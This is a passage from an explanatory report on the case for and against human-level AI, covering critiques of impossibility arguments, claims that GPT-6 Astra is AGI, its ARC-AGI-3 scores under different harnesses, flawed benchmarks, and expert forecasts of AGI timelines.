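But over time a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Wealth therefore typically shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If four players start with £100 each and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses, after two rounds they have £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average has risen to £110.25, although three of them have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average over all possible sequences is more than £13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 52 pence.

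Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning, whose mathematical guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. Under that assumption, a trained system should do about as well on new cases as it did on the test cases. If the world keeps changing, the guarantees no longer hold. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is always changing, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

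The gamble does not support that step. Its odds never change, so data from past rounds are a good guide to the next one. A player can also calculate a good strategy, and a simple program could find it. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win or 0.9 after a loss, and typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems and that success in modelling it would not carry over to them. But if the gamble can be modelled, non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model mathematically, and their argument depends on their separate claim that complex systems are impossible to model this way.

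Rapaport, who worked at the same university as Smith, disputes that claim in his review of the book's first edition. He distinguishes "cannot" in the sense that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully from "cannot" in the sense that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and compare it to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only statements about "existing" mathematics and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary revolution in mathematics would not come.

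Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a machine needs exact predictions to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that only mathematical proof provides. Human drivers offer no such proof, and all models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads. Rapaport suspects that a mind that tried to consider everything would be unable to act.

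Human learning is the hardest case for the argument, because people also learn from a limited past and live in the same changing world. If no learner could cope with such a world from past experience, people couldn't either. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people do cope, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They are strict materialists, so they can't attribute this ability to anything non-physical. They answer that the brain is a physical system that nobody can model, so nobody can put what it does into a computer. They reply to the argument from physics in the same way, saying that simulating a brain would require measuring the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could do.

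However, engineers would need that starting state only to copy a particular brain, and they may not need a theory of the brain either. Evolution produced brains without one, and nobody wrote equations for English before training language models on it. Landgrebe and Smith count trained networks as implicit mathematical models and say that these will also fall short. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how well learning systems will handle new situations, and test results can count against it. They predict, for example, that machines will fail constantly renewed tests whose material was absent from their training. Yet they concede that models show measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist the flaws they criticise in popular benchmarks.

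Only the arguments' warning about changing conditions holds up. Good results on past cases do not guarantee good results on future ones, and a system that cannot adapt will fall behind people who can.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith have no mathematical proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human thinking may be a form of computation, and so that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle. They claim to prove that producing it by learning from human data is intractable, which means that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

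They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with error-free data on how people behave in different situations and free use of any learning method, present or future. The task they set Ingenia, AI-by-Learning, has this form:

- **Given:** a maximum program length K, and a way to draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours.
- **Task:** find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

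Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). This is a very weak requirement for human likeness, because both ε(n) and δ(n), the chance that Ingenia finds such a program, can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

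The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, under standard assumptions about which problems have fast solutions.

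Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would exist. If repeated attempts failed, it would be almost certain that none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Ingenia has no fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades, however impressive it looks, will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

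Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument changes the meaning of D. The task description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one that no fast method can learn.

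Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. The moves people make in chess, for instance, obey the rules. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged, and the proof then implies that no one can train a network to classify those photographs, which people have been doing since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

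One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers whose output no learner could predict, so human behaviour contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do much more with pen and paper, but then their written working could be included in the data, which would make learning easier. If the data leave out a secret key, a machine will fail to predict the coded message, but so will any person who lacks the key, and that failure has little to do with intelligence.

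Children are further evidence that the general result does not settle the human case. They learn to behave like people within about two decades, from far less data than Ingenia has. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, then a child's learning is a computation that finishes in reasonable time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a child has to learn only actual human behaviour and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning it.

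Computer scientists call such a head start an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had one that suits photographs, because its design makes it look for the same small features, such as edges, in every part of a picture. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem does imply that a learner needs some bias suited to its subject, since no method learns everything quickly. Nobody knows whether engineers can find one that suits all human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find it, but he knows of no proof that finding it is impossible.

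## Have today's systems already reached human level?

Some people think human-level machine intelligence already exists. In February 2026, four academics argued in Nature that current language models have general intelligence. In September, executives at OpenAI and at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, said AGI had arrived or was arriving with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra.

### The argument in Nature

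Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Erika Johnson, who summarised their comment for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in those fields. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either.

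They think no single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into levels. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the next, it wins olympiad gold medals and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels.

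The evidence for the lowest level is strong. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That was more often than they chose the real humans, and far above the 30% Turing had predicted.

The comment also answers objections, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of them alongside replies from readers, many of whom are philosophers. One objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and his colleagues consider the demand for a body anthropocentric. They answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. But Daniel Story points out that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it refers to the tasks that a *human* can do. If some of those tasks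 involve movement, the alien could be intelligent without being an AGI.

Another objection is that language models need far more data than children do. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. That is true of chess, but learning is part of many jobs. A new lawyer has to pick up a client's preferences from a handful of contracts, and one who needed ten thousand couldn't do the job.

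Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects any reliance on behaviour. He argues that a big enough look-up table could in principle give a suitable typed reply to anything, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers matters. Like Searle's argument, this one does not affect a definition based on performance.

Maudlin's point does weaken the comment's claim that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We can do that because we know what abilities people usually have. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also remember a conversation from last week, but we can't assume the same of a machine without checking.

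*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the four for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because a system could have general intelligence but be unable to do many of the tasks that AGI requires.

### The claims about Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called the definition of AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

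Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that the post also promoted bringing 400,000 more online. Huang had said the same before, and had recently suggested that the term "AGI" was effectively meaningless.

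Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he calls the statement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

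Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. The lack of a definition also means that nobody can show Astra is not an AGI, so it is more useful to ask what Astra can do.

### ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and that humans can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who completed the same level.

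A language model cannot play such a game unaided. It needs a harness, a program that describes the screen to the model, passes its moves to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play it can see. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and several settings for how much the model reasons before it moves:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
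| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and each model has to select what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

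OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. This left Sol with a list of recent moves and a few brief notes, but no memory of its plan. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

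Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the Provider Adapter is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move. With that harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, though it has an obvious interest in a low human score.

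Better memory might help other models just as much. Strands Agents, which supplies software for AI agents, says its own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the vendor's claim holds up, a model that people weren't calling AGI already had much of the ability.

ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, says in Information Age that the games measure "a very specific part of AGI", namely fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which critics had long said such models could not do. But the evidence comes only from games with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

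### Mathematics, long tasks and other tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or test, so it compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing.

The mathematics results are the most impressive. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. It also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The AGI Society cautions that outside mathematicians still have to scrutinise the proof, and that Astra does not have all the abilities shown across several systems.

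Models can also complete much longer tasks on their own than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, it put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is two working days, which is much shorter than most jobs. A model that fails half the time on tasks of that length also needs somebody to check its work.

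Astra's scores on practical work are lower. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An average person might score lower, so these figures don't show that Astra is worse than people at such work. But a human expert who could solve nearly all the FrontierMath problems would probably fail fewer of these computer tasks, so Astra's mix of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's.

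The comparison has large gaps. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot account for. Researchers have also proposed testing whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar house or earn a university degree, and whether a machine can do ordinary paid jobs. The society notes that several proposed dimensions of intelligence have not been directly tested on Astra.

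### Scoring ability by ability

The most systematic attempt to find such gaps is the one based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give each of ten abilities a maximum of 10 points. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored as follows:

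| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |
| **Total** | **57 out of 100** |

GPT-4, from 2023, had scored 27. In August 2026, the framework's website still listed only these two models. Astra would presumably do better, especially at reasoning, but the total could be misleading, because a system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90.

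Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Most people would call him intelligent, but he could not have done a job that required him to remember the previous week. A system that scores zero for memory could likewise be intelligent and still be unable to do many tasks.

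*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the framework also leaves out six physical or sensory domains of the psychological model it is based on, including touch and the sense of movement. A system could therefore score 100 and still be unable to do a physical task such as tying a shoelace.

### Faulty tests

Test scores can overstate or understate ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues. It adds that a test-taker may look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar, which is roughly what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

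SWE-bench Verified had both problems. In this benchmark, models repair faults in real software, and automatic tests check the repairs. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they may have remembered answers rather than worked them out. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could have lost up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

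Contamination is less likely to explain Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it used for the main scores. On most other benchmarks, a high score is hard to interpret unless someone has checked both the questions and the training data.

### What is still missing

Today's systems fall furthest short of humans in learning on the job. Astra can learn a game while playing it, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that "the learning dies with the run". It adds that today's models do not adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does.

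Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt, and that scratchpads have worked surprisingly well. He is right that only the results should count. Notes work well for facts, such as which client wants paper invoices, but they may work less well for the unwritten know-how that Dreyfus described. An employee who forgot everything overnight and read a diary each morning would know the office rules, but might never get better at calming an angry customer.

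Reliability is also uneven. Walsh said that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This was a prediction, not a test result, but earlier models did fail in this way. Chen and his colleagues reply to complaints about invented facts by saying that people have false memories too. One reader of Daily Nous answers that a professor can usually say where their knowledge is thin, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This difference matters in practice because an employer can plan around weaknesses that a worker admits to.

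The evidence for Astra covers areas such as reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work, but almost no physical work. There is also little evidence about open-ended work, where nobody has specified the goal or what would count as success. ARC Prize says its next tests might measure open-ended innovation. In the Nature comment, Chen and his colleagues concede that current models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, but they compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Such a system can be intelligent and still be unable to run a department, which requires setting goals and acting unprompted.

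### Which definitions do current systems meet?

Marcus prefers a tougher standard, a list of ten tasks that he drew up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus wrote in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten. After Huang's announcement, he credited Astra with one or two. Forrester objects that Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection is fair, since one task is to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which almost no human could do.

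Forrester's own standard, by contrast, is too lenient. In its first stage, an AGI only has to act effectively within a specific field under close supervision, which is hardly general intelligence.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, Todd says that AI clearly does not meet a definition of AGI on which people would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. Some people argue that the raw intelligence is there and only the surrounding software is missing, but Todd replies that building that software is a big part of the challenge. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support both sides, because better memory software made an enormous difference but had to be built first.

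| Definition | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Turing's prediction of a machine passing for human in a short typed conversation | Yes |
| Chen and his colleagues' breadth and depth | Yes for many self-contained intellectual tasks; disputed as a test of AGI |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes, barely, by Forrester's own judgement |
| ARC Prize's standard of acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Shown only for small games |
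| Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | GPT-5 did not; nothing published for Astra settles it |
| OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and very unlikely if physical work counts |
| Preferred to a human for almost any job | No |
| Marcus and Brundage's eight tasks out of ten | No |

Today's systems have not reached human level across the full range of human intellectual tasks. They beat most people at many tasks that have a clear goal and can be finished in a few hours or days, but nobody has shown that they can learn a job over months and do it dependably. Better notes and memory software might be enough to close that gap, which would make it more an engineering problem than one requiring new discoveries. If they are not enough, continual learning could be one of the missing ideas whose arrival McCarthy thought nobody could predict.

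## How probable do forecasters think it is, and by when?

Most forecasters think human-level machine intelligence will probably arrive this century, but their dates range from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the newest results from a regular panel of experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also polls superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

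AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors of papers at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out. The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. The Metaculus dates below come from its list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

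The AI Futures Project is the small group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest forecast.

| Forecast | Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Experts: 80% before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters: 80% and 2047 |
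| AI Impacts, all tasks (Portfolio) | 1,580 AI researchers in all, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations (Portfolio) | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a typed Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |
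| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a long, adversarial Turing test and exams in many subjects, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | The authors, November 2026 | A company would rather have only automated AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

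The earliest dates in the table are for the narrowest targets. A system could pass everything on either Metaculus list and still be unable to do most jobs. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers only AI research, so a company might reach it with a system that no hospital or law firm could use unsupervised. The project separately predicts that other abilities will follow quickly.

### What the institute's figures imply for 2050

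The institute's headline year is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The experts gave 2050 as the median year only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80%. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

On the same assumption, the experts also put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.80 gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

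These products are only approximate, because the two medians may belong to different people. Suppose the panel had three members:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

The medians in the two middle columns match the institute's, but the median panellist gives a 25% chance by 2050, not 40%. With other answers, the true figure could be above 40%. Getting it exactly requires multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median.

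The forecast is also for when panellists agree that the machine exists, which could be years after it is built. The academics who argued in Nature that AGI already exists are still a minority among researchers. The cost limit would delay the date too, because it excludes a machine that does a lawyer's job perfectly but costs ten times a lawyer's pay. The institute's main text describes the threshold as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder.

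Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, though. The AI Impacts question covers every task, including physical ones, so its target is harder to reach than the institute's. Yet its respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042, while the institute's experts would give about 25% by then. The AI Impacts respondents also answered more than a year earlier, before much of the recent progress. The two groups seem to have different expectations, perhaps because one consists entirely of AI researchers and the other includes economists and policy specialists.

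A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the institute's expert forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

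### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence that the wording of a question affects the answers comes from the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They randomly assigned 2,778 researchers to several versions of the questions.

Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

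The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The second date ought to be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap narrowed to 56 years in the 2024 round.

Grace and her colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they noticed two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date, and the phrase "every task" may not bring one to mind.

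Another change of wording had a large effect on forecasts for the same event. Half the respondents saw a probability and gave a number of years, as in "how long until there is a 50% chance?" The other half saw a number of years and gave a probability. For the automation of all tasks, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out.

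People with settled views would not be so easy to sway. The surveys do show that few AI researchers think human-level machine intelligence is impossible or certain to be centuries away, but the difference between a median of 2042 and one of 2052 doesn't mean much.

Who answers may also skew the results. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. People who are optimistic about a field may be more likely to join it and to answer questions about its future. But Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster progress, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

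### Why some people expect it soon

The case for early dates relies on extrapolating trends. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that take seconds. If that trend continues for a few years, systems would be able to work alone for months.

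Better models have kept the trend going by bringing in revenue that pays for more computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that a leading company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow soon to roughly five- to sevenfold a year, which is still very fast.

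Their favourite method of forecasting uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the uplift in August 2026 at 2 and the doubling time of the excess at five months. He thought that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones once the uplift reached about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

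log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the date is less precise than it looks. Nobody knows the starting value well, and people mostly estimate it by asking programmers how much faster they feel. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

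In November the group again moved its forecasts to earlier dates, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

A less mathematical reason to expect early dates is that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

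### Why others expect it later

A trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it. A laboratory that spends $10 billion on computing this year and triples the amount annually would need $810 billion in four years, and long before that it might be unable to find enough electricity or chips. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, it added power shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply. Its predicted dates then shifted later by about four years, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* in the Japanese trade press.

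Data could run short as well. Eli Lifland, another of the project's authors, guesses that accounting for data properly would push his forecasts a bit later, especially where companies can't rely on AI-generated data. The shortage may be worst for the most skilled work, because there are far fewer records of how great surgeons or negotiators decide what to do than there are competently written emails.

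The other doubt is whether more computing power will supply every ability that a job requires. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander worries that AI might get stuck on continual learning in a way that notes and scratchpads can't fix. He also expects a worldwide bottleneck in computing power around 2028. But he takes the trends seriously, and gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This wide range seems sensible, given that he sees good arguments on both sides and can't test them yet.

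Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the frontier companies. Company researchers can see models before the public does, but their careers and often their savings depend on AI doing well. Academics have their own reason to be cautious, because their field lost money and respect in the "AI winters", the slumps that followed earlier overpromising.

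### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The respondents were judging whether current approaches would lead to AGI, though journalists and sceptics sometimes cite this figure as if three-quarters of experts had rejected AGI altogether. Someone can doubt current approaches and still be quite sure that another will work. Nor can we infer dates from their answers, because someone who thinks a new method is necessary may expect it next year. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time, and AI companies have changed their methods a good deal since the survey.

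A smaller survey from October 2026 separates these questions. Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. Of these researchers, 52.4% think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9% think nobody can build it. 66% say AGI will arrive within five years or already exists, including 22.3% who say it already exists. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% must be in both groups. Some of those people presumably expect the breakthrough very soon.

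The survey had only 103 respondents, so these percentages can't be taken as the view of the whole field. But people can clearly doubt current methods and still be confident about AGI. Those doubts even support the argument that one researcher's idea could speed up progress, because that argument depends on current methods lacking something a person could find.

### How good have past forecasts been?

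Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't happened, or at least people don't agree that it has. The closest substitute is the record on smaller AI milestones, some of which experts predicted much too early and others much too late.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about future events, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, but it happened in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so a few such surprises are normal on a list of 172 questions. This one still looks bad, because the forecasters had plenty of evidence on the topic.

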